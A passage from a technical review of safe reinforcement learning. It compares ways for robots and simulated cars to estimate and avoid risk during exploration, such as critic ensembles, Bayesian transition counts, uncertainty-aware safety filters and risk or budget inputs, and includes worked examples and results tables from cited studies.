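However, the distance doesn't measure chance. After many crossings on ice, the agent would give cell 1 a risk of 0, although it falls in from there three times out of four. A similar problem occurred in the parking task when García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering and set σ to 0, so that the agent took no exploratory risks. The car kept hitting the wall. The extra noise often pushed it into unfamiliar states, where the risk function called the controller, but this didn't prevent the collisions.

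The method also assumes that similar states need similar actions. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) objects that nearby states may not be similarly safe. For example, a car one step from a cliff edge is close to a car that has just gone over it. García and Fernández tested only on tasks where Euclidean distance was known to work, which excludes tasks that use camera images.

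### Disagreement between networks

Disagreement among neural networks can indicate how unfamiliar a state is, without a store of past states. The designer trains several networks on the same task, with different starting weights and often different samples of the data, as in the Bootstrapped DQN agent on the island. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where there is plenty of data. Where data is scarce, their answers depend more on their starting weights, so they tend to disagree.

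Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used such an ensemble to predict a robot's chance of collision from camera images. The cost function took the uncertainty of this prediction into account, so the robot moved slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and sped up as the uncertainty fell. Any early collisions therefore happened at low speed. The researchers tested the method on a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car.

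Later methods differ in how they turn disagreement into a measure of risk. Suppose five critics each estimate the failure probabilities of two actions, one familiar and one unfamiliar.

| | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 0.11 | 0.35 |
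| Highest estimate | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Average of the two highest | 0.105 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation alone | 0.006 | 0.13 |

The third row corresponds to the method in *Don't Trade Off Safety*, which acknowledges that its caution leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest estimate, so that one critic's underestimate can't get an action through the filter. It describes this as a heuristic, not a guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives more weight to the critics with the highest estimates, much like averaging the top two. It separately uses the standard deviation to control how strongly the filter changes an action.

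*BCPPO* (2026) penalises only the disagreement between critics, because its algorithm already accounts for the average cost elsewhere. It warns that disagreement does not prove that an action is unsafe. Critics may disagree because they have little data or because their training is unstable.

The five critics can also agree on a wrong estimate. If none of them has trained on a failure, they all output low risks, and they may not disagree about a hazard that looks like open floor.

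Running several networks also takes time, which matters for a filter that checks every action. *SEVI* replaces the ensemble with a single network that outputs both a risk and an epistemic uncertainty. Its filter uses both, so it can reject an action with a low predicted risk if the uncertainty is high.

### A Bayesian model of transitions

Mitta and colleagues count what happens after each action and use the counts to calculate how uncertain the risk is. Their agent works in a world with a finite number of states. It can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, but it doesn't know where its actions will take it.

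For each state and action, the agent keeps a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the counting example to more than two outcomes. The prior gives each possible next state a number α, and the agent adds 1 to it each time the action leads there. The expected probability of a next state is its α divided by the sum of all the αs.

The agent then calculates the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps, assuming it will choose the safest-looking action at each later step. It estimates the variance of this risk with a linear approximation, which adds up the variances and covariances of the transition probabilities, weighted by how strongly each probability affects the risk.

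Suppose an agent takes ten steps from cell 2 of the corridor, always trying to move right, and slips twice into cell 1. Both times, its next step from cell 1 succeeds. With a uniform prior, it estimates the slip probability as 3/12 = 0.25 in cell 2 and 1/4 = 0.25 in cell 1. The only way to fall in within two steps is to slip twice in a row, so the risk from cell 2 is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Its variance is approximately

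0.25² × 0.0144 + 0.25² × 0.0375 = 0.0032

which gives a standard deviation of 0.057. The first term comes from cell 2 and the second from cell 1, where the agent has taken only two steps. Cell 1 therefore accounts for 72% of the variance, so the calculation also shows which cell the agent should learn more about.

To turn the mean risk and its variance V into a decision, Mitta and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality. With confidence C, the risk is at most

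Φ = mean + √( V · C/(1 − C) )

At 90% confidence, this adds three standard deviations. For the agent in the example, the bound would be 0.23, although the true two-step risk is 0.04. The inequality is conservative because it must hold for distributions of any shape. For the agent with ten safe attempts, it gives a bound of 0.31, while the exact 90% limit is 0.19.

The agent may choose only among actions whose Φ is below the designer's limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk. The confidence C falls towards 0 as the agent revisits a state, so the method gradually stops penalising uncertainty.

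In the main test, an agent crossed a narrow bridge on a 20-by-20 grid, where it slipped in 4% of its moves. The three priors differed in the probability they assigned to a move succeeding.

| Initial belief that a move succeeds | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 500 | 424 | 32 |
| 75% | 0.01 | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
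| 96% (correct) | 0.01 | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| 96% (correct) | 0.003 | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

The method had far fewer falls than Q-learning, and it was safest when the agent overestimated its chance of slipping. At a limit of 0.01, the agent that expected to slip in a quarter of its moves fell in much less often than the one that knew the correct figure, seemingly because of its pessimism. This pessimism helped less when the agent could also move diagonally. It then crossed the bridge only 18 times in 500 episodes and fell in 15 times.

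The second row shows that a strict limit can cause accidents. With the weakest prior, lowering the limit from 0.33 to 0.01 raised the share of episodes that ended in a fall from 11% to 28%. If one of five reachable cells is unsafe, every untried action has an estimated risk of 0.20, so no action meets the 0.01 limit and the agent picks one at random. If the outcome is safe, the estimate for that action drops to 0.17, so it looks like the safest choice next time. The estimate falls below 0.01 only after 96 safe attempts. Mitta and colleagues found one agent that kept choosing to stand still in a cell near the danger until it slipped out.

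In a second test, based on the game Pac-Man, the agent looked two or three steps ahead for a ghost. It reached a 75% success rate after 311 episodes with the two-step horizon and 275 with the three-step horizon. Q-learning never succeeded in 1,500 episodes. Mitta and colleagues note that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so it may have helped only as a stricter limit would.

### RACER, a car that avoids uncertain returns

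A table of counts is not practical for a car on rough ground. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) uses an ensemble of critics, each of which predicts a distribution of returns. The spread of each predicted distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, while differences between the critics represent epistemic uncertainty.

RACER averages its critics' predicted return distributions into one and trains the policy to maximise the CVaR of that combined distribution, here the average return over the worst outcomes. Suppose one critic predicts a 100% chance that an action will earn 10 points, while another predicts an 80% chance of 10 points and a 20% chance of a crash that earns 0. In the combined distribution, the chance of a crash is 10%.

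| | First critic | Second critic | Average of the two | Combined distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Averaging the critics' separate CVaRs gives 5, but the combined distribution has a CVaR of 0. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the combined distribution can never be higher than the average of the separate ones. Disagreement between critics can therefore lower an action's CVaR but never raise it, without any extra penalty.

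Two further mechanisms control how the car explores. Its speed limit starts low and rises only when a higher limit would improve the CVaR, and the critics learn to be uncertain about speeds above the current limit, which the car hasn't tried yet. This approach requires the designer to know which actions are cautious, which is easy for driving speed but not for every task.

Stachowicz and Levine trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive a figure-of-eight course outdoors. During training, it crashed twice with RACER, never above 2 m/s, and four times with a version of SAC, twice above that speed. RACER also reached a higher final speed, 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s. These crash counts are too small to prove much by themselves, but they also ran each method five times in simulation.

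| Method | Flat ground: rollovers | Flat ground: speed (m/s) | Bumpy ground: rollovers | Bumpy ground: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Removing epistemic uncertainty raised rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. About three quarters of the improvement over SAC remained without it, because of the CVaR objective and the speed limits. The comparison with the safety critic is less fair because that method normally learns from failures in a separate practice environment, which it did not have here.

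In one recorded rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the danger, and the average return stayed high while the CVaR dropped sharply. This shows why disagreement among the critics is useful early in training, when most of them have not yet learned from the few crashes.

However, RACER's policy responds in the same way to disagreement between critics and to chance. If both critics in the example predicted a 10% chance of a crash, the combined distribution would be the same. The car would avoid the action just as strongly, although more data would confirm the risk in this case and might remove it when the critics disagree.

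### Safety filters that avoid the unfamiliar

The Latent Safety Filter can miss a danger that is missing from its world model's training data. In one simulation in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, the training data had no examples of a car entering a forbidden region. When the imagined car drove into that region, the model predicted that it would jump instantly to a safe place elsewhere, and the filter detected no danger.

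The paper's method, UNISafe, treats transitions that the model can't predict reliably as failures:

1. An ensemble of networks predicts the features that will follow an action. Each network outputs a bell curve, whose width represents aleatoric uncertainty.
2. The epistemic uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. This is the split used for the newcomer in the unfamiliar corridor, but with Rényi entropy instead of Shannon entropy because it is easier to compute here.
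3. The filter replaces the original margin ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and κ(ε − u), where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor.
4. The usual recursion calculates the safety value from this new margin.

The robot therefore avoids unfamiliar situations and states that would inevitably lead to them. This is an advantage over a plain alarm, which may go off only when the robot has no familiar way back.

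Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε using recordings the ensemble was not trained on. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar. It can't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition, because nobody has recordings of the unfamiliar situations.

The uncertainty has to describe the transition, not just the predicted state. In the car example, the predicted state looked ordinary. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter that checked only the rarity of the predicted state recognised 56% of the unsafe states. UNISafe recognised 95% and still classified 93% of the safe ones correctly.

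In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter trained only on successful attempts | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance of the predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
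| UNISafe with aleatoric uncertainty | 64% | 25% | 11% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the Latent Safety Filter, but more attempts timed out. On a real robot playing Jenga, it also reduced collapses when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower.

UNISafe's predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, and its ensemble is separate from the world model, so it may not reflect the world model's actual uncertainty. The safety value also ignores aleatoric uncertainty, so on ice UNISafe could classify cell 1 as both familiar and safe.

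### Does unfamiliar mean dangerous?

UNISafe and PI-SRL both treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. García and Fernández explicitly assume that every unsafe state lies outside the familiar region. This assumption is more plausible when careful people or controllers collected the data, because they will have avoided dangerous places. If a state is missing from their data, that is some evidence that it is dangerous. If the data came from random movement, a state may be missing just because it is hard to reach.

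In the block test, detecting unfamiliar events reduced failures, but also learning from labelled failures reduced them further. One filter was trained only on successful attempts, so it could detect failures only as unfamiliar events. With this filter, 28% of runs failed, compared with 41% without a filter and 20% with UNISafe, which was also trained on labelled failures.

A filter can also make the opposite error and block a harmless action, which is easy to overlook because it causes no accident. The shorter route to the garage was unfamiliar to the parking agent at first but turned out to be better. An agent that has never been to cell 1 would avoid it in a dry corridor just as it would on ice.

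### Stay away or find out?

An agent that avoids states because it knows little about them may never learn more, since the states it avoids stay unfamiliar. The opposite approach is optimistic exploration, in which the agent assumes that uncertain actions will turn out well, so it tries them and learns what they do.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an algorithm of this kind, ORAC, with WCSAC on a task where a robot presses buttons among hazards. The limit on the average cost of the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes was 10. These are the results with two cost critics.

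| Limit applies to | WCSAC: reward | WCSAC: cost in that share | ORAC: reward | ORAC: cost in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst half | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| Worst quarter | 11.8 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 11.3 |

Optimistic exploration did not lead to a more dangerous final policy here, and ORAC met the limit in one of the two tests. But each algorithm had only four training runs, and results differed widely between runs. The figures also don't include the robot's accidents during learning, which are the main objection to optimism.

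The two approaches are easier to reconcile when the agent can learn about a danger from a safe distance. In an unknown corridor, an agent in cell 3 can test the floor by trying to step right. If it slips, it learns that the floor isn't dry while it is still two cells from the water. In cell 1, the first slip would put it in the water. Kahn and colleagues' robot and the RACER car apply the same idea to speed, since an error at low speed does less damage and still provides information.

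Learning in a safe environment works only if what the agent learns there also applies in the dangerous one. Otherwise, someone has to supply the missing information, or the agent has to accept some risk to get it.

Mitta and colleagues let the agent accept more uncertainty over time, but their rule is crude. The required confidence depends on how often the agent has visited a state, not on how often it has tried the action in question. After many visits, the agent evaluates even an untried action by its mean risk alone, which comes entirely from the prior.

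### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

An exploring agent needs to know which part of its uncertainty more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a 2024 critique of the standard split, argued that finite data provide only an estimate of that part. The counting example supports this objection. Ten attempts without a fall give an estimated aleatoric variance of 0.0705 on any floor. The true value for cell 2 is 0.055 on the damp floor and 0 on the dry one, where more data would remove all of the agent's uncertainty.

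Researchers also disagree about what an ensemble measures. BCPPO treats disagreement between the critics' average predictions as separate from aleatoric uncertainty, while UNISafe argues that the variance of such predictions mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The counting formula suggests that both are partly right. After 100 attempts from cell 2, an agent with 50 falls on ice has a standard deviation of 0.049, while one with 6 falls on the damp floor has 0.025. Both figures shrink with more data, so they reflect what the agent does not know. But both agents have made the same number of attempts, so the figure for ice seems to be higher only because outcomes there are noisier.

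An imperfect separation of the uncertainties can still be useful. In the block test, separating them helped the robot finish more attempts but did not make it noticeably safer. The epistemic version of UNISafe left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 28% for the version that used the variance of the predictions. Their failure rates were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be chance. In the simpler driving test, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 93% and 94%.

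RACER suggests that an agent may not need to separate chance from ignorance if it only has to avoid bad outcomes, because either can lead to a crash. Combining them is a more serious mistake in exploration, because an agent that sought out the most uncertain outcomes would keep returning to cell 2 on ice, where each attempt is as unpredictable as a coin toss no matter how many it has already made.

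## Does giving the agent a risk measure as input make it safer?

In simulated robot tasks, agents that received a learned risk measure as an extra input usually had fewer accidents during training and earned more reward. In simulated driving based on recorded traffic, the same input helped some algorithms and harmed others. All of these agents also had a cost limit, and a test without the penalty for unsafe behaviour suggests that a risk input does little by itself.

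### Four algorithms on four tasks

Mani and colleagues trained four constrained algorithms, CPO, TRPO-PID, CRPO and Sauté RL, with and without the output of their steps-to-cost model, which estimates how many steps away the next unsafe state is. TRPO-PID adjusts its penalty weight according to the size, history and trend of the violation. CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. Sauté RL (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent the remaining amount of its cost limit. The steps-to-cost model started untrained, so the risk input gave the agents no advance knowledge of the task.

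In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. In another, a car had to drive through traffic with a cost limit of 1 per episode, and any collision added to the cost. The results are averages over five training runs, given with their spread. Drops and costs are totals for all of training.

| Algorithm | Pen: return | Pen: drops | Driving: success (%) | Driving: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
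| CPO | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 6,667 ± 363 | 9 ± 10 | 2,715 ± 366 |
| CPO with risk input | 7,176 ± 1,392 | 4,797 ± 931 | 47 ± 34 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 ± 2,641 | 6,629 ± 445 | 8 ± 17 | 2,471 ± 1,326 |
| TRPO-PID with risk input | 5,963 ± 1,384 | 5,311 ± 741 | 12 ± 29 | 2,001 ± 1,014 |
| Sauté RL | 3,831 ± 1,783 | 9,100 ± 2,557 | 8 ± 9 | 10,170 ± 1,196 |
| Sauté RL with risk input | 4,094 ± 1,007 | 6,316 ± 1,634 | 15 ± 12 | 8,682 ± 814 |
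| CRPO | 7,893 ± 2,576 | 5,752 ± 1,146 | 22 ± 24 | 2,966 ± 732 |
| CRPO with risk input | 8,800 ± 985 | 4,626 ± 447 | 53 ± 18 | 2,889 ± 549 |

With the risk input, CPO dropped the pen 28% less often and its return rose by 73%. Some of the other differences are too small, relative to the variation between runs, to mean much. For example, CRPO's driving cost fell by 77, but the spread between runs was more than 500.

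The other two tasks, reaching goals and pressing buttons, came from Safety Gym. The cost here is per 100 steps.

| Algorithm | Goals: return | Goals: cost | Buttons: return | Buttons: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 1.64 ± 0.06 |
| CPO with risk input | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.49 ± 0.03 | 2.21 ± 1.16 | 1.53 ± 0.05 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 ± 2.61 | 1.09 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.73 | 1.13 ± 0.06 |
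| TRPO-PID with risk input | 7.31 ± 2.85 | 1.07 ± 0.02 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | 1.08 ± 0.02 |
| Sauté RL | 3.63 ± 1.73 | 1.08 ± 0.02 | −1.45 ± 0.56 | 1.09 ± 0.02 |
| Sauté RL with risk input | 4.46 ± 1.25 | 1.05 ± 0.01 | −1.01 ± 0.61 | 1.04 ± 0.01 |
| CRPO | 7.49 ± 1.56 | 1.58 ± 0.13 | 1.47 ± 0.68 | 1.58 ± 0.05 |
| CRPO with risk input | 10.49 ± 4.64 | 1.51 ± 0.02 | 3.12 ± 0.99 | 1.53 ± 0.02 |

The risk input improved all 32 averages in the two tables. Luck could explain several of the individual differences, but probably not the whole pattern.

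Safety improved much less in Safety Gym, where the cost fell by 2% to 7.5%. This is partly because a constrained algorithm steers the cost towards a set limit with or without the extra input, so most of the benefit appears as higher reward. The limit was 10 per episode, which corresponds to 1.0 in the table because an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps. Every agent's average cost over training was above this limit, even with the risk input.

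Mani and colleagues also tested CPO and CRPO on three simulated walking robots, where a fall counts as a failure. The risk input improved safety, learning or both in each case. With CRPO, for example, a four-legged robot fell much less often but earned about the same return.

### Past behaviour or current behaviour?

Mani and colleagues compared their usual steps-to-cost model (the last row) with two alternatives, each as an extra input to CPO.

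| Risk input | Learned from | Effect on CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability (one number) | Current policy | No improvement |
| Steps-to-cost distribution | Current policy | Some improvement |
| Steps-to-cost distribution | Current and past policies | Largest improvement |

The paper's explanation for the first row is that the input duplicates information CPO already has. CPO's cost critic estimates future cost under the current policy, and when only accidents incur a cost, that future cost is closely related to the failure probability.

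That explanation is incomplete. The cost critic influences how the policy changes during training, but the policy does not receive the critic's output when it chooses an action. Repeated information can also be useful. In the island experiment, the distance to water helped an agent whose observations already included every water cell.

Another possible reason is that the failure probability of a good policy gives little information about where the danger is. For an agent that has learned to walk to the right in the dry corridor, this probability is 0 in every cell. A model that also learns from earlier, random steps still predicts more danger near the water. Those predictions are wrong for the current policy, but they indicate where the hazards are.

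Mani and colleagues explain the difference between the last two rows similarly. They argue that past policies visited more of the state space, and that an input based on them changes less with each policy update. The last two rows differ only in the data, so they are good evidence that older episodes help. The first row differs from the last in both the data and the form of the output. Mani and colleagues did not test a single failure probability learned from past policies, which would have shown whether the distribution itself matters.

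### Reusing the model on another task

A map of hazards should remain useful when the agent's goal changes. To test this, Mani and colleagues trained the steps-to-cost model on the button task, then used it on the goal task. The robot's sensor normally reports each type of object separately, so its readings have a different length in each task. The researchers merged them into a single scan that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in every direction.

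A new CPO agent learned faster and met the cost limit sooner with the transferred model than without a risk input, even when the model stayed frozen. A model trained from scratch on the goal task led to a better final policy than the frozen one, because the costly states are distributed differently in the two tasks. Continuing to train the transferred model on the goal task gave about the same final performance as training from scratch, and the agent met the limit sooner.

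The transferred model also worked with cost limits other than the one used in its training. This makes sense because the distance to the next hazard doesn't depend on how many hazards the designer tolerates. But both tasks use the same robot and similar hazards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would transfer to a different robot or a new kind of hazard.

Performance also depends on the safety horizon and the bin size. On the driving task, it declined slightly when the horizon exceeded about 50 steps, which Mani and colleagues attribute to the larger number of inputs. Their main driving experiment used four-step bins, although smaller bins worked better, so the method may perform better than those results suggest.

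### Learning from camera images

A learned risk input might be especially useful when the observation is complicated. Mani and colleagues trained CPO on the goal task with three kinds of sensor data: LiDAR (laser distance readings), depth images and colour images. The average results are below, with the changes calculated from them.

| Sensor | Return: CPO | Return: with risk input | Change | Cost: CPO | Cost: with risk input | Change |
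|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 6.45 | 11.63 | +80% | 1.61 | 1.49 | −7.5% |
| Depth | 3.78 | 9.44 | +150% | 1.91 | 1.66 | −13.1% |
| Colour | 2.54 | 8.13 | +220% | 2.00 | 1.70 | −15.0% |

The paper reports larger cost reductions of 19.67%, 27.47% and 30.01%, which match the reductions in cost *above the limit*. With LiDAR, for example, CPO's cost is 1.61 against a limit of 1.0, and the risk input lowers it by 0.12. This is 19.67% of the 0.61 excess, but 7.5% of the total cost.

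Mani and colleagues conclude that the risk input becomes more important as observations become more complex. The absolute gains in return support this less clearly than the percentage gains do. The input added a similar amount with each type of observation: 5.2 points with LiDAR, 5.7 with depth images and 5.6 with colour images. The percentage gain rises mainly because plain CPO earns lower returns with images. The cost reductions did grow, from 0.12 to 0.30, but with colour images the spread between runs was more than 0.30.

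### Driving on recorded roads

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested the steps-to-cost input on traffic recorded from real roads. The scenarios came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing from each. A simulator replayed them, and the other vehicles could react to the agent's car.

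The experiments covered five algorithms, each trained with and without the risk input, using four random seeds. The algorithms were CPO, TRPO-PID, a version of CRPO, and two that add different kinds of penalty to PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O. The safety horizon was 60 steps, divided into bins of two, so the policy received 30 extra numbers. A collision or a step off the road has a cost of 2, so an average cost of 2 corresponds to about one such event per drive.

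| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

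The average cost fell in 7 of the 10 comparisons and rose in the other 3. The success rate rose in 6 and fell in the other 4. Both measures improved in only 4 comparisons. Averaged over the five algorithms, the cost on Waymo fell from 1.95 to 1.43 and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%, while on nuPlan the cost rose from 2.42 to 2.78 and the success rate stayed at 75%. P3O was the only algorithm that improved on both measures on both datasets.

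CPO had some of the largest gains in Mani and colleagues' tests, but its success rate fell on both datasets in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's. They suggest that CPO's strict limits on policy updates, combined with a prediction of danger, make the agent too cautious in complex traffic. That explanation doesn't fully fit their results, because the share of Waymo drives in which the CPO agent left the road rose from 16% to 21%.

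Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of these differences are statistically significant. Their tests compare agents with and without the input on the same 1,000 scenarios. A significant result shows that the trained agents drive differently, but not that another training run would produce the same difference. The spreads they report also describe variation between scenarios, so they don't show how much results varied between the four seeds. The significant differences include an increase in TRPO-PID's cost on nuPlan.

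The reported effect sizes overstate the effects. The paper gives an effect size of 0.85 for PPO-Lagrangian's rise in success on Waymo, on a scale where 0.5 or more is large. But with 1,000 pairs and a rise of nine percentage points, the stated formula can't give more than 0.30. A value of 0.85 is possible only if the calculation leaves out scenarios in which both agents succeeded or both failed.

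### Unfamiliar roads and noisy sensors

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested the agents on the dataset they had not trained on.

| Algorithm | nuPlan to Waymo: cost | nuPlan to Waymo: success | Waymo to nuPlan: cost | Waymo to nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.12 → 2.63 | 76% → 72% | 2.13 → 0.86 | 79% → 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 → 1.45 | 75% → 60% | 2.85 → 1.61 | 65% → 49% |
| TRPO-PID | 2.95 → 5.43 | 42% → 69% | 9.70 → 3.25 | 56% → 65% |
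| CRPO | 7.61 → 3.81 | 90% → 71% | 2.50 → 4.56 | 75% → 77% |
| P3O | 2.22 → 2.68 | 74% → 92% | 3.23 → 1.79 | 75% → 56% |

The risk input didn't reliably help agents on unfamiliar roads. It lowered the cost in 6 of 10 cases and raised the success rate in 5. The cost fell for four of the five algorithms when they were trained on Waymo, but for only two when they were trained on nuPlan. The Waymo scenarios are more varied and contain 85 vehicles on average, compared with 52 in nuPlan. With the risk input, CPO drove better on nuPlan after training on Waymo than after training on nuPlan itself.

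A lower cost can simply mean that the car drives less. When PPO-Lagrangian moved from nuPlan to Waymo, the risk input cut its cost by 58% but reduced the average share of the route completed from 73% to 37%. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the risk input when low cost matters most, although adding the input lowered its success in three of four comparisons.

The results with sensor noise were more consistent. Agents trained on Waymo were tested on 500 scenarios at each noise level, with random noise added to their LiDAR readings. Plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with the risk input stayed below 3 throughout. The risk input also made the agent's steering and acceleration vary much less across noisy versions of the same observation.

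It is unclear why this works, since the steps-to-cost model computes its output from the same noisy readings. The model may have learned to ignore small errors, which would give the policy a steadier signal. The policy may also have come to rely less on LiDAR for some other reason. An agent that reacts less to noise could also react less to real obstacles, though the low costs suggest this was not a serious problem here. The tests did not cover other kinds of sensor failure, such as those caused by rain or glare.

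The steps-to-cost model took 52 milliseconds per prediction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider this minimal, but it would be about half the time between decisions for a car that makes ten a second.

### How much of the budget is left?

Sauté RL gives the agent a simpler input, the part of its cost limit that it has not yet used. In the version that Sootla and colleagues tested, this budget z starts at the limit d, and the agent subtracts each new cost from it:

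z₀ = d

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)

The agent receives its usual reward as long as z is at least 0. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty n at every step instead. The designer can apply both changes to the environment and then use almost any learning algorithm.

Suppose the agent in the icy corridor climbs back into cell 1 after each fall, and each fall costs 1. With a remaining budget of 2, it exceeds the limit only if it falls three more times, which has a probability of 0.42. With a remaining budget of 0, one more fall is enough to exceed the limit, which has a probability of 0.75. Like the cost rank in RAC, the remaining budget as an input lets the agent behave differently in the same cell.

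If n were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected score would keep every episode within the limit, not just the average across episodes. This is impossible in some environments. For example, if the agent on ice has to keep moving, it can always fall once more, whatever its budget.

The budget reflects only past costs, so an agent with an unused budget sees the same number in cell 1 as in cell 3, and on a dry floor as on ice. Mani and colleagues think this is why Sauté RL did badly on their pen and driving tasks. With such low cost limits, the budget doesn't change until the first accident, which is too late to warn the agent.

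To see whether the input or the penalty was responsible for the results, Sootla and colleagues removed each in turn. They used TRPO, an ordinary algorithm without a cost limit, on two tasks: balancing a double pendulum and swinging a single pendulum upright.

| Version | Double pendulum | Single pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Budget input and penalty | Safe, with good performance | Safe, with good performance |
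| Budget input only | Much like plain TRPO | Not described |
| Penalty only | Safe but too cautious | Competitive performance |

On the double pendulum, the agent that received its remaining budget as input, but no penalty, behaved much like one with no safety measures, because nothing discouraged it from exceeding the budget. The agent with only the penalty stayed safe but left much of its budget unused, because its input didn't show how close it was to the limit. The penalty was therefore necessary for safety, and adding the input improved performance.

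On the single pendulum, the agent did not need the input because every test started from nearly the same position. By the time it reached a given state, it had usually used about the same amount of its budget, so the state was a good predictor of the remaining budget.

The budget input also lets a designer change the limit after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few episodes exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept more episodes within the limit.

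Sauté RL aims for a safe final policy and doesn't address accidents during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) presents Simmer, a method meant to reduce these accidents by changing the starting budget as the agent learns. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Simmer made exploration safer in experiments.

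### Penalising only episodes that exceed the limit

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) argue that adding the accumulated cost to the state is not enough to enforce a limit on the average cost, because a single high-cost episode is little evidence about the average. They combine this input with a penalty of λ times the episode's entire cost, which applies only when that cost exceeds the limit.

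Their example has three routes. Two of them each give a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third gives a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The average cost may be at most 4, and the agent has to take each route at least 10% of the time.

An ordinary constrained algorithm subtracts λ times the cost on every route, so the low-cost route is best when 3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ, or λ > 2.5. Jiang and colleagues subtract the penalty only on the two high-cost routes, so the low-cost route is best when 3 > 8 − 5λ, or λ > 1. They argue that needing a smaller penalty can help an agent reach a safe policy sooner.

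With either penalty, the agent takes the low-cost route 80% of the time and earns an average reward of 4. Its average cost is 3.4 by these figures, although the paper gives 3.8. The agent could do better by taking the high-cost routes half the time, which would raise its average reward to 5.5 and its average cost to exactly 4. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always satisfies the limit, but in this example a fixed penalty that does so also makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

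### Risk as something to predict

A designer can also use risk to shape what the agent's network learns, without showing the estimate to the policy. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called FCSRL:

1. An encoder turns the state into a list of features.
2. One network predicts the features of the next state from the current features and action.
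3. Another network predicts a *feasibility score* from the features. Its target is 1 if the current step has a cost, and otherwise γ times the predicted score of the next state.
4. The encoder learns from the errors in both predictions.
5. The policy receives the features, along with the original state if the state isn't an image.

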